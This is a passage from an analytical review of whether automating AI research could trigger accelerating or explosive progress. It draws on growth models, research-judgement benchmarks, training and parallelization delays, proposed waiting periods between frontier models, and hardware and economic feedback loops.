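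Acceleration sustains itself if

1 × 6.5 × ε > 1,

so ε has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or 0.154. Each additional point on the index then has to raise research productivity by about 15%. The 4.5 points gained from doubling efficiency would together roughly double research effort, which is what it takes to double efficiency again. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

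The estimate of 9% per point comes from spreading Anthropic's self-reported fourfold gain over 16 points. It is probably too high even if staff reported their gains accurately, because it measures staff output, while the threshold applies to total research effort. If the elasticity of research effort with respect to labour is one third, a fourfold gain in staff output raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

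The threshold is uncertain too. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, as Ho estimated in February 2026, the return to research is 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold drops to about 7%. But OpenAI has increased the share of research compute it spends on coding agents a hundredfold, which suggests that research effort has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. That would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

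Figures published since then do not clearly put the loop above 15%. Under Kwa's equations, Anthropic's 45-fold rise in code per engineer implies a 3.7- to 12.2-fold labour speed-up. Even a 12.2-fold speed-up would give only about 5% per index point over the same 16 points if labour's elasticity is one third, or 9% if it is 0.55. The models behind the newer figures probably score higher on the index, which would spread the gain over more points and make it smaller per point.

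However, an average may not reflect a recent increase. Cunningham and colleagues think ε is probably rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. In a note for METR, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

They also suggest a way to calculate ε from a company's budget. In their model, one more point on the index is worth about as much as 15–30% more copies of the AI. The effect on total research effort is this gain multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend just over half its research budget this way to reach the threshold, and no company has published its share.

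### Which tasks are left

Much of the work people still do involves judgement: choosing a problem, designing experiments and deciding what the results mean. AI is now very good at some of this, at least when it can easily measure success.

The best evidence comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which compared 20 models with 24 human experts on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. Each model or expert proposed experiments, and the same AI coder carried them out on a single chip for up to 40 hours. This separates the quality of the experiments from the ability to write code. If the best expert needed 40 hours to reach a score and a model reached it in 20, the model had a compute multiplier of 2.

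The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts, including their wages. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before.

The quality of the models' final answers improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Late in a run, a small improvement can take many hours of computing, so a slightly better researcher can save a lot of compute. That saving is valuable to a company short of chips, but it does not mean the models are finding much better solutions.

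They also didn't invent much. Jaffe and Sherburn had another model compare 540 of the submissions, and about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs, with published research. It found no component that was new to the literature. But the human experts' submissions contained no inventions either, so the test is weak evidence that people are better at inventing. Forty hours on one chip may be too little to develop a new idea.

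The models also had a clear score to aim for, whereas researchers at AI companies often have to work out for themselves what counts as progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had been able to see their scores, so the lower figure understates how the model would compare with people under equal conditions. With only four problems, the drop could also be due to chance.

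Some of the models' weaknesses were quite basic. The strongest human researchers began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than this variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, so it was less able to tell a real improvement from luck.

Models do worse when they have to judge an idea before anyone has tested it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Models then had to choose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs where the researchers had a clear favourite. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance,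 although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

This test used so few pairs that each model's score could be off by about 10 percentage points. It also treated the proposal researchers preferred as the right answer, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time when the proposals answered different questions, so it must have disagreed with them on most of the pairs that answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same question put too much weight on how well each one answers it. This seems like a fairly specific fault, which training might correct.

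Other tests give conflicting results about which part of judgement is hardest for AI. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in 2026. The models often chose the same topics as human researchers but rarely the same concrete approaches. Expert reviewers who did not know which proposals came from AI gave the worst ratings to proposals that matched no human paper, which suggests that these were not generally good ideas that people had missed.

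*Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found almost the opposite in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published, but mostly failed to choose better questions.

These results are easier to reconcile if feedback matters more than the type of task. In Jaffe and Sherburn's test, a model could try an approach, see its score and adjust, whereas the models in *IdeaTaste* had to propose an approach without trying it. Choosing a research question gives the least feedback, because it may take years to find out whether the answer was important. The forum post *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) similarly argues that in safety research, AI can take over problems with a measurable score, but people still have to decide which scores are worth improving.

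*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) also concludes from early results on an Epoch AI test of innovation that AI cannot yet automate AI research.

Research could still accelerate greatly even if people have to keep choosing the problems. Suppose choosing problems makes up 5% of research tasks and AI never learns to do it. In Tadepalli's model, research capacity could still grow to 20 times that of the human staff if σ is 0, and to 400 times if σ is 0.5. The acceleration would end at that limit, but a company could make many years' worth of progress before reaching it.

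### What better experiments add to the loop

Better judgement can also strengthen the feedback loop by making each experiment more useful. Cunningham and colleagues left this effect to later work, and Jaffe and Sherburn have since estimated it. Since December 2025, the compute multiplier has doubled with every 4.6-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so each point has made experiments about 15% more productive. Each point's contribution to total research effort is that 15% multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to AI-directed experiments.

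Suppose a company has no human researchers and spends 30% of its research budget on running AI researchers and 70% on experiments. If each point on the index is worth 25% more copies, then

ε = (0.3 × 0.25) + (0.7 × 0.151) ≈ 0.18,

which is above the threshold of 0.154. Without the improvement in experiments, ε would be only 0.075.

Suppose the company spends a third of its budget on people, 10% on running AI researchers and 57% on experiments. Even if AI directed every experiment, ε would be about 0.11, and acceleration would not sustain itself. Jaffe and Sherburn similarly find that when a third of the budget goes to people, the loop can sustain itself only if experiments take less than about 30% of the budget and higher capability is worth a lot relative to extra copies.

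They describe these calculations as naive extrapolations. The 95% interval for the 4.6 points runs from 3.1 to 8.8, and if the true figure is 8.8, each point makes experiments only about 8% more productive. The calculations also assume that judgement improves as quickly in huge experiments at AI companies as in small ones with clear scores. If the value of more capable AI researchers already includes some of the benefit of better experiments, the calculations count that part twice.

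### Why an acceleration may come in spurts

Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts, but these will fade when AI helps with only some of a model's algorithms, because each improvement to an algorithm reduces its share of the remaining computation.

Suppose training a model has two necessary stages, each using 50 units of computation, and AI helps researchers improve only the second one. The table shows what happens each time they halve the computation the second stage needs.

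| Computation in the second stage | Total computation | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement in the second stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 1 | 0.50% |
| 25 | 75 | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 12.5 | 62.5 | 1.60 | 0.20% |
| 6.25 | 56.25 | 1.78 | 0.11% |

The last column is the elasticity of overall efficiency with respect to the second stage, one of the numbers multiplied together in the feedback loop. After three halvings it is less than a quarter of its original value, so the loop is less than a quarter as strong if nothing else has changed. A loop that began well above the threshold could therefore soon fall below it, even while AI was still improving the second stage.

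The length of a spurt depends on how much of the process AI can improve. If the second stage had used 95 of the 100 units at the start, overall efficiency could have risen almost 20-fold before the first stage stopped it. That is more than four doublings, or nearly three years of progress if training efficiency doubles every eight months.

Spurts of progress are most likely in work that AI can check easily. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with running models efficiently, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, than with designing new kinds of model. The progress that Jaffe and Sherburn measured also came mostly from tuning and combining known methods, and it may slow if further gains require new ideas.

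In another model, Cunningham and the METR researcher Manish Shetty compare AI research to picking apples. AI quickly picks the apples it can reach, but then has to wait until it can reach higher. Each new AI model could therefore bring a burst of improvements followed by a slowdown. If those improvements are enough to build a model that can reach higher, another burst follows. Otherwise, progress again depends on people and more chips.

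## The time each round of improvement takes

If each new AI model brings a burst of improvements, the pace of progress depends on how soon the next model follows. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in which the waits shrink so fast that progress becomes infinite. AI systems take over the research that makes computer chips faster, and the first doubling of speed takes them two years. On the new chips they think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is

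2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

Infinitely many doublings fit into four years, so computing speed would pass every finite level before the four years were up.

Ord, who revives the example, points out that faster chips have required more and more labour and capital, and that physical limits would end the series of doublings. The timetable would also be impossible to keep, because the thirteenth doubling would have to take just over four hours, including the time to design and manufacture the chips.

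### Why a minimum step rules out infinity

In Solomonoff's equations and in the growth equation behind the condition r > 1, improvement is continuous. Ord objects that real feedback loops work in steps, because a discovery speeds up research only after someone has built it into a working system. He compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises about once every tenth of a second. In AI research, each step can take months or years.

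Ord uses "generation time" to mean the time it takes to complete one round of the improvement loop. It might be decades for a new way of manufacturing chips, months for a better way of training a model, and seconds for an agent that rewrites its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold will probably soon run out of useful changes if the model inside stays the same.

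If every round of improvement takes at least some minimum of *T* years, capability cannot become infinite by any date. At most *t* ÷ *T* rounds can finish in *t* years. Capability starts at a finite level and each round adds a finite amount, so it is still finite after *t* years.

Even if each round of improvement takes a full year, capability can grow faster than any exponential. If capability starts at 2 and each year's new model squares it, it goes to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. An exponential multiplies by the same number every year, but here the multiplier rises from 2 to 4, 16 and 256, so it eventually exceeds any fixed number.

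In this example, capability doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, while each generation still takes a year. Reports that AI capability is doubling faster and faster therefore do not show that the loop is getting shorter.

### Ord's theorem

Ord also worked out what happens if generation time has no minimum. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times that successive trips take, and let ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ and so on be the gains in capability from each. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if

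T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

Capability grows past every level by some date if infinitely many rounds of improvement fit into a finite time and their gains add up to infinity. Both conditions are necessary. If the times the rounds take add up to infinity, only finitely many rounds can happen before any given date, so the total gain by then is finite. If the gains add up to a finite amount, capability stays below a fixed level however many rounds there are.

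Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the rounds of improvement shorten quickly enough, however large the gains from each round. If the rounds take 1 year, then ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, the total time grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. But if the *n*th round takes 1 ÷ n^1.01 years, which is only slightly shorter, infinitely many rounds fit into about 101 years. Gains of 1, ½, ⅓ and so on are then enough to make capability infinite.

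Even then, capability would have risen by only about 14 units after a million trips. By contrast, a system with enormous gains could pass any useful level within a few years without ever reaching infinite capability. Ord stresses that running today's progress ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, would fit a decade of advances into each year and bring many of the same dangers.

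### What early measurements can tell

Ord's test case is an AI system whose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. Under the standard growth equation, a rising growth rate means that capability is heading for infinity. But if the rate simply keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, capability grows roughly as

e^(0.05t²),

where *t* is the number of months. That is about a 1,300-fold rise in the first year, yet capability is finite at every later date.

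Early measurements can't establish whether an explosion will happen, because both of Ord's conditions depend on the whole future of the loop. A process that looks weak now could strengthen later, or an apparently explosive one could reach a minimum generation time. Estimates of r above 1 are still evidence for an explosion, but Ord recommends also tracking how quickly generation times are falling and how much further they could fall. He suggests governments could require AI companies to report these times, especially for pretraining, the long initial training run, and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

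The choice of measure matters too. METR's time horizon could in principle rise to infinity, but this would only mean that AI had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks METR tests. Such a system might still be slow to learn or lack creativity.

### From human speed to machine speed

Ord thinks that generation time is very likely to have a minimum. If each trip also improves capability by a constant percentage, an explosion would go through four phases:

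1. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at roughly its historical rate.
2. AI takes over more of the work and generation time falls, so the growth rate rises.
3. Generation time reaches its minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
4. Capability approaches a limit and levels off.

The two exponential phases could differ greatly in speed. If each generation is twice as capable as the last, capability doubles every year when a generation takes a year, but rises 4,096-fold a year if the minimum time per generation is a month. At that faster rate, a million-fold improvement would take 20 months. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that the total room for efficiency gains after full automation is between a million-fold and ten thousand trillion-fold.

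The third phase depends on each generation bringing the same percentage gain. If each generation instead adds a fixed amount, growth is linear once generation time reaches its minimum. If better AI researchers find larger percentage gains in each round, growth can keep accelerating even after the rounds stop getting shorter, as in the squaring example.

An intelligence explosion could stop far short of perfect intelligence. Ord lists several possible limits, including the design of today's neural networks, the performance of the best possible silicon chip, and a lack of training data.

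### How long it takes to train a new model

Training runs are the most obvious obstacle to shortening each round of improvement. Chan and colleagues report that runs can take three months or more, and say there is no direct evidence on how much such slow processes would hold back progress.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration. Its central assumption is that, after full automation, the efficiency of AI software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. But for the whole cycle to go twice as fast, training also has to take half as long. A company can halve training time by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The pace therefore doubles after six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so the acceleration takes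 about 20% longer.

Retraining causes a proportionally larger delay if progress would otherwise accelerate faster. If one doubling of efficiency were enough to double the pace of progress, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed to two. On Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings of efficiency, and retraining would raise this to about 3.6. Progress would then take about 23 months to become ten times faster, instead of 17.

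All this assumes that companies have already been shortening their training runs as research sped up. Forethought also built a simple model of what happens if they have not. In this model, algorithms double in efficiency about once a month when full automation begins, and the company continually retrains its AI. The new algorithms make little difference at first, because the AI has already had a full-length training run with the old ones. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite, which can happen in the model because continual retraining has no minimum step.

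| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | Without retraining | With retraining, first run of 30 days | With retraining, first run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run lasts 100 days, and two to two and a half times as long if it lasts 30 days. Forethought concludes that an explosion in under ten months is unlikely if training still takes three months when full automation arrives. It published the analysis as a rough research note and has limited confidence in the methods.

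The smaller estimate of 20% depends on training runs getting shorter in advance, and there is little sign so far that they are. Forethought gave three months as the typical length in March 2025, and Chan and colleagues gave three months or more in 2026, when AI was already doing much more of the research.

But a company could shorten its runs quickly if it wanted to. Cutting a run from 100 days to 30 on the same chips, without making the model less capable, takes 1.7 doublings of training efficiency. That is about eight months of progress at the rate Chan and colleagues assume for today, and less than two months at one doubling a month. A company in the middle of an intelligence explosion would probably give up that much progress to get shorter runs, so the 100-day column seems to overstate the delay.

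Companies can also improve an existing model, or make it cheaper to run, without retraining it from scratch. Forethought left these improvements out of its analysis of retraining and thinks they might allow a very fast intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far such methods can go. Ord's point about scaffolds suggests that these improvements would extend each burst of progress, but that the company would eventually need a new model to start another.

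### Work that has to be done in order

Training is only one of the steps that take time. Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, argues that research in general can absorb only so many workers at once. He develops the argument formally in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D* and explains it with the example of a robot factory in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, make and test them, and then use the results to decide what to try next.

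The standard growth equation has no such limit. It allows for duplicated work through λ, but every doubling of the workforce still speeds up progress by the same proportion, whether it adds a thousand researchers or a billion. With enough researchers, progress in the equation can be arbitrarily fast.

Trammell adds what he calls parallelization technology, the tools and methods that let researchers divide up work and combine the results. Examples include a simulator that lets engineers test many changes to a factory at once, and Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of agents. Research effort then depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or this technology.

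To see what this does to the feedback loop, let the number of researchers who can work together usefully grow as A^q, where *A* is algorithmic efficiency. The workforce itself grows in proportion to *A*. If *q* is at least 1, coordination keeps up with the workforce and the condition for acceleration is still r > 1. If *q* is lower, coordination eventually becomes the scarcer input, and progress accelerates only if

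*q* × *r* > 1.

With *r* at 1.39, an explosion requires *q* to be above 0.72, which means each doubling of efficiency must increase the number of researchers who can work together by more than about 65%. A *q* between 0.72 and 1 gives a slower explosion than a *q* of 1 would. At exactly 0.72, growth would become steadily exponential, probably at a much faster rate than today's.

Nobody has measured *q*. Trammell thinks that in the past, a shortage of researchers usually limited progress more than a shortage of ways to coordinate them, so historical data are a poor guide to what would happen with millions of AI researchers. He still expects automation to produce a technological explosion, but he thinks the usual evidence for it is incomplete, especially on timing.

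Two things limit how much research can happen at once. Experiments contain computations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but do not make each one finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities* (2026) models this second problem with researchers who can either make a discovery or catch up on what others have found. The frontier moves faster in a larger community, so each researcher spends more time catching up. The speed of progress rises only with the square root of the number of researchers (a λ of 0.5), so a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times faster.

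AIs that do research may catch up on existing knowledge more easily than humans, because a new copy can start with everything an existing copy knows, and copies can share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large one-time jump in how many can work together, after which further increases would again take research. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a million of them may explore fewer ideas than a million different researchers would. Trammell thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

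The problem could also get worse as the workforce grows. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 0.75 but notes, crediting Trammell, that a growing population of AI researchers might start with the tasks that are easiest to divide. Researchers added later would then work on tasks that are harder to divide, and λ would fall.

AIs doing research could partly make up for slow experiments by thinking faster. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* asks readers to imagine a company with fewer researchers and much less time than today's laboratories, but the same total computation. If we expect that company to make much less progress, we should also expect much more progress from a company with many more researchers who work much faster. This is a fair reply to the idea that extra minds are useless, but faster thinking does not shorten the experiments,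 so Amdahl's law still limits the overall speedup.

Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, for a fixed time. Researchers could see how many agents can work on the problem before adding more stops helping, and whether better coordination tools raise that number. The fixed time matters because over a longer period, progress would also slow as the easy improvements ran out.

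### Rules that set a minimum time

Governments or companies could also impose a delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes that AI legislation include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He recommends that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

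Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei called the 14 days an experiment and said it might get longer (Constantin, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, 2026). Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's security and alignment.

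The effect of a waiting period depends on how long the rest of the cycle takes. If training takes 90 days and nothing else takes any time, a 14-day wait makes each cycle 16% longer and a 60-day wait makes it 67% longer. If training took only ten days, the same waits would make each cycle 2.4 times and 7 times as long. A waiting period would therefore slow progress most if training had become very short, which is when an explosion would otherwise be fastest.

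These figures are upper limits, because research would not stop during the wait. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest model of an intelligence explosion. A 60-day wait for every new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are small because the company keeps using its previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei hoped that slowing down would provide an extra year or two.

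The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of full recursive self-improvement from a critical level of capability. He finds it discouraging that six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, even if no useful research happens during any of them.

A waiting period limits the number of rounds, but not how much each round achieves. A 60-day minimum would allow about six rounds a year. Capability would grow 64-fold in that year if each round doubled it, and a million-fold if each round multiplied it by ten. Ord also mentions a possible limit on how much capability may increase in a month. That would restrict the gain directly, but regulators would first have to agree on how to measure capability.

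## Chips, money and the wider economy

Most of the calculations so far hold the stock of chips fixed. Over several years, though, AI companies will buy more and better chips, and AI could help to design, build and pay for them. These slower loops could sustain an acceleration even if the software loop is too weak to do it alone.

### Three slower loops

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two feedback loops involving hardware. In the chip technology loop, AI takes over research at companies such as Nvidia (which designs AI chips), TSMC (which makes them) and ASML (which supplies chipmaking machines). This research produces better chips, which are used to train and run better AI. In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of making more chips, from mining the raw materials to building the factories.

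| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it sustains acceleration by itself | Room for growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | about 3 months to train a new model | 50% | a trillion-fold |
| Chip technology | many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | 65% | a million-fold |
| Chip production | years to build new factories | 80% | 100,000-fold, using energy captured on Earth |

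All these numbers are Forethought's, and it calls them very rough. The probabilities don't account for regulation, conflict or anything else people might do to slow the process.

Forethought expects AI to take over the three kinds of work in the order shown in the table. AI companies can record their own researchers' work and train models on it, but much chip-making knowledge passes from expert to apprentice at other companies. Hardware experiments also happen in the physical world, so it is harder to check automatically whether an AI system has done well. Chip production comes last because it needs advanced robots.

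In a third slow loop, better AI earns more revenue or attracts more investment, and the company spends the money on chips. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this can happen within one AI company or across a whole economy, and that it is already happening at the company level. One company can grow quickly by outbidding others for existing chips, but growth across the whole world has to wait for new factories, buildings and electricity.

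80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* suggests that the feedback loops through chips, robots and money may take five to 20 years to transform the world, compared with months for the software loop. It also illustrates why investors might fund these slower loops. If a chip costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker, that work could bring in $20 or even $200 an hour. The price of such work would presumably fall as chips became plentiful, but at first the income from each chip could buy several more.

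### Why the slower loops may be stronger

Chip research has a much better record than software research. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold. That is about 20 doublings of output for 4.2 doublings of input, which gives an r of nearly 5.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) also starts from an r of about 5, then adjusts it. Human thinking makes up perhaps 60% of what goes into hardware research, so r for thinking alone is about 3. Better chips also let companies train more capable models, which might double r to 6. Forethought then lowers r to about 4 because the easiest improvements are gone, and lowers it further because experts think today's chip technology is approaching its limits. These adjustments are guesses, but r could be well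 below 4 and still be above 1.

The argument about chip production is simpler. If robots can do every job needed to make robots and chip factories, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. That alone puts r at exactly 1, so growth would be exponential. Any improvement in the robots' technology would push r above 1, whereas growing scarcity of raw materials would push it below. Forethought's 80% figure therefore depends on innovation outpacing scarcity, as it has in the past.

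Forethought also points to the human population, which reached 200 million around the year 0 and then doubled five times, with the doublings taking 1,100, 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people produced more ideas, which allowed the world to feed still more people. But Thorstad uses the same history as a warning, because population growth has slowed sharply since then.

When several loops run together, Forethought adds up their values of r. It estimates a 75% chance that software and chip technology together would sustain acceleration, and a 90% chance that all three loops together would. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough would be 82.5%. Forethought's 75% is lower because one fact could weaken both loops, for example if extra intelligence did not help much with research.

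### Research sectors that help one another

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) formalize this reasoning. In their model of the economy, research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others. For example, better software provides more AI researchers to design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers to improve software. Higher economic output also pays for more research.

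Whether growth accelerates depends on the combined strength of all these effects. The table shows an invented example with only two sectors.

| | When software is 1% better | When chips are 1% better |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly improvement in software rises by | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| Yearly improvement in chips rises by | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Neither sector would accelerate by itself, because 0.9% and 0.5% are both below 1%.

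If software gets 2% better and chips get 1% better, the yearly improvement in software rises by (0.9 × 2) + (0.4 × 1) = 2.2%, and that in chips rises by (0.3 × 2) + (0.5 × 1) = 1.1%. In both sectors, the percentage rise in yearly improvement is 1.1 times the percentage rise in the level, so both growth rates rise.

Only a two-to-one mix of gains gives the same multiple in both sectors. That multiple, 1.1, is the table's dominant eigenvalue. Growth accelerates if the eigenvalue is above 1. If the two sectors helped each other only half as much, with 0.2 and 0.15 in place of 0.4 and 0.3, the eigenvalue would be 0.96 and growth would gradually slow.

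This test also explains why Forethought can add the values of r for software and chips. Suppose AI does all the research in both sectors, and the AI workforce grows in proportion to both software efficiency and the power of the chips. The eigenvalue is then above 1 exactly when the two values of r add up to more than 1. Software with an r of 0.6 and chips with an r of 0.5 would accelerate together, although neither could alone. But the test does not include delays, so even with a combined r well above 1, acceleration could start slowly if each new chip takes a year or more to reach data centres.

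### How little automation the model needs

In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about the paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate how much work AI would have to take over to cause explosive growth. Automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough, and automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating a task in the production of goods and services.

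In their best-known simulation, which they matched to recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and output becomes infinite within six years. Infinite output is impossible, so the six years are better read as the time by which growth becomes too fast for the model to describe.

The result leans on several assumptions:

- Software research is fully automated at the start, so the six years do not include the time it takes to get there.
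- Tasks have an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1, so tasks that only people can do slow growth but never put a ceiling on it.
- Past estimates of how quickly ideas get harder to find still apply when research goes many times faster.
- The economy can turn higher output into more computing power. The column names physical limits on building chips as something that could change the timing.

The assumption about σ matters most when AI does 5% of the tasks in a field of research. Suppose the AI workforce in such a field grows a million-fold. If σ is 1, the field's research capacity doubles, and it keeps rising if the workforce grows further. If σ is 0.5, capacity can never rise by more than 11% under Tadepalli's formula, however many AI workers there are.

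Davidson and colleagues agree that such bottlenecks are important. They show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks fast enough, a condition much like the one Tadepalli found for AI research. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to reach very fast growth. The model is therefore better evidence that several weak feedback loops can add up to a strong one than that this will happen in six years.

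### The money loop inside one company

Cunningham and colleagues use the same kind of test for AI companies. They add the strength of the software loop to that of the loops that run through money. If the total is above 1, acceleration sustains itself. They did not estimate the strength of the money loops, partly because they expect those loops to be slower.

A rough estimate is possible from their other numbers. If each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research 9% more productive, the software loop has a strength of about 0.6, so the money loops have to supply another 0.4 for the total to reach 1. Assuming a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on chips for training, each point would have to raise revenue by about 6%. If each point makes research only 3% more productive, as a labour elasticity of one third implies, revenue would have to rise by about 12% per point.

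If a company's revenue quadrupled while its models gained 16 points, its revenue would have grown 9% per point, which is between the two thresholds. But better models wouldn't account for all of that growth, because some would come from having more chips to serve customers and from people getting used to AI. The calculation also assumes that the company can buy as many chips as it likes without driving up their price, which may be realistic for one company but not for all of them at once.

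### Growth that follows the chips

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches a less dramatic conclusion, even though AI in his model can eventually do every economically valuable task. Better algorithms reduce the computation each task needs until it reaches a minimum, and the world's total computing power grows by a constant percentage each year.

Restrepo distinguishes tasks that growth cannot do without, such as producing energy, from others such as live entertainment. AI eventually takes over all the essential ones, so people no longer hold growth back. Output then depends on the amount of computing power and on the level of technology, which AI also improves. Ideas get harder to find at a rate set by the exponent β, and in the long run

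growth rate of output = growth rate of computing power × (1 + 1/β).

In this model, 1/β is the same as r. Output grows faster than computing power because some of the computing power goes into science, which makes the rest more productive. But if computing power grows at a steady rate, output does too, so AI that does all the world's science raises the growth rate without making it keep rising.

Steady growth could still be extremely fast. By Restrepo's figures, the world's computing power rose a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, or about 29% a year. If it kept growing at that rate and r was 0.32 (Bloom and colleagues' central estimate for the US economy), output would eventually grow by about 40% a year. That is above the 30% a year that Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give as the usual meaning of "explosive growth", so part of the disagreement between the two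 models is over how to define the term.

The real difference lies in where the chips come from. Restrepo takes the growth of computing power as given. In Davidson and colleagues' model, higher output pays for more of it. Adding that one link to Restrepo's model changes its conclusion. If the economy spends a fixed share of its output on chips, then

growth rate of computing power = a constant × level of technology.

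Growth in computing power improves technology, which makes computing power grow faster still, and both become infinite in finite time. This happens no matter how quickly ideas get harder to find, and even if algorithms can't become any more efficient. Restrepo notes that an explosion in his model would need an exploding amount of compute.

The two models differ in whether a richer economy can keep adding chips in proportion to what it spends on them. Land, energy, materials and construction time could each prevent that. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth and thought most of them unlikely to be decisive. But they listed physical bottlenecks in production among the key open questions, and thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted.

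Even Restrepo's assumption of constant growth is a simplification. He cites an estimate that the world's computing power could eventually rise from about 10²¹ operations a second to 10⁵⁴. An economy that reinvested heavily would approach that limit sooner, and growth would then slow in both models.

### What money is buying now

More spending currently produces more computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the world's AI chips tripled in 2025. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total at more than 15 million equivalents of the H100, the Nvidia chip that led the boom in 2023.

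Leading AI companies have increased their computing power faster than the industry as a whole. OpenAI's rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic's is probably growing even faster, since Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in revenue and funding. Much of the world's AI computing power belongs to neither company, so both can keep outgrowing the industry for a while by taking a larger share.

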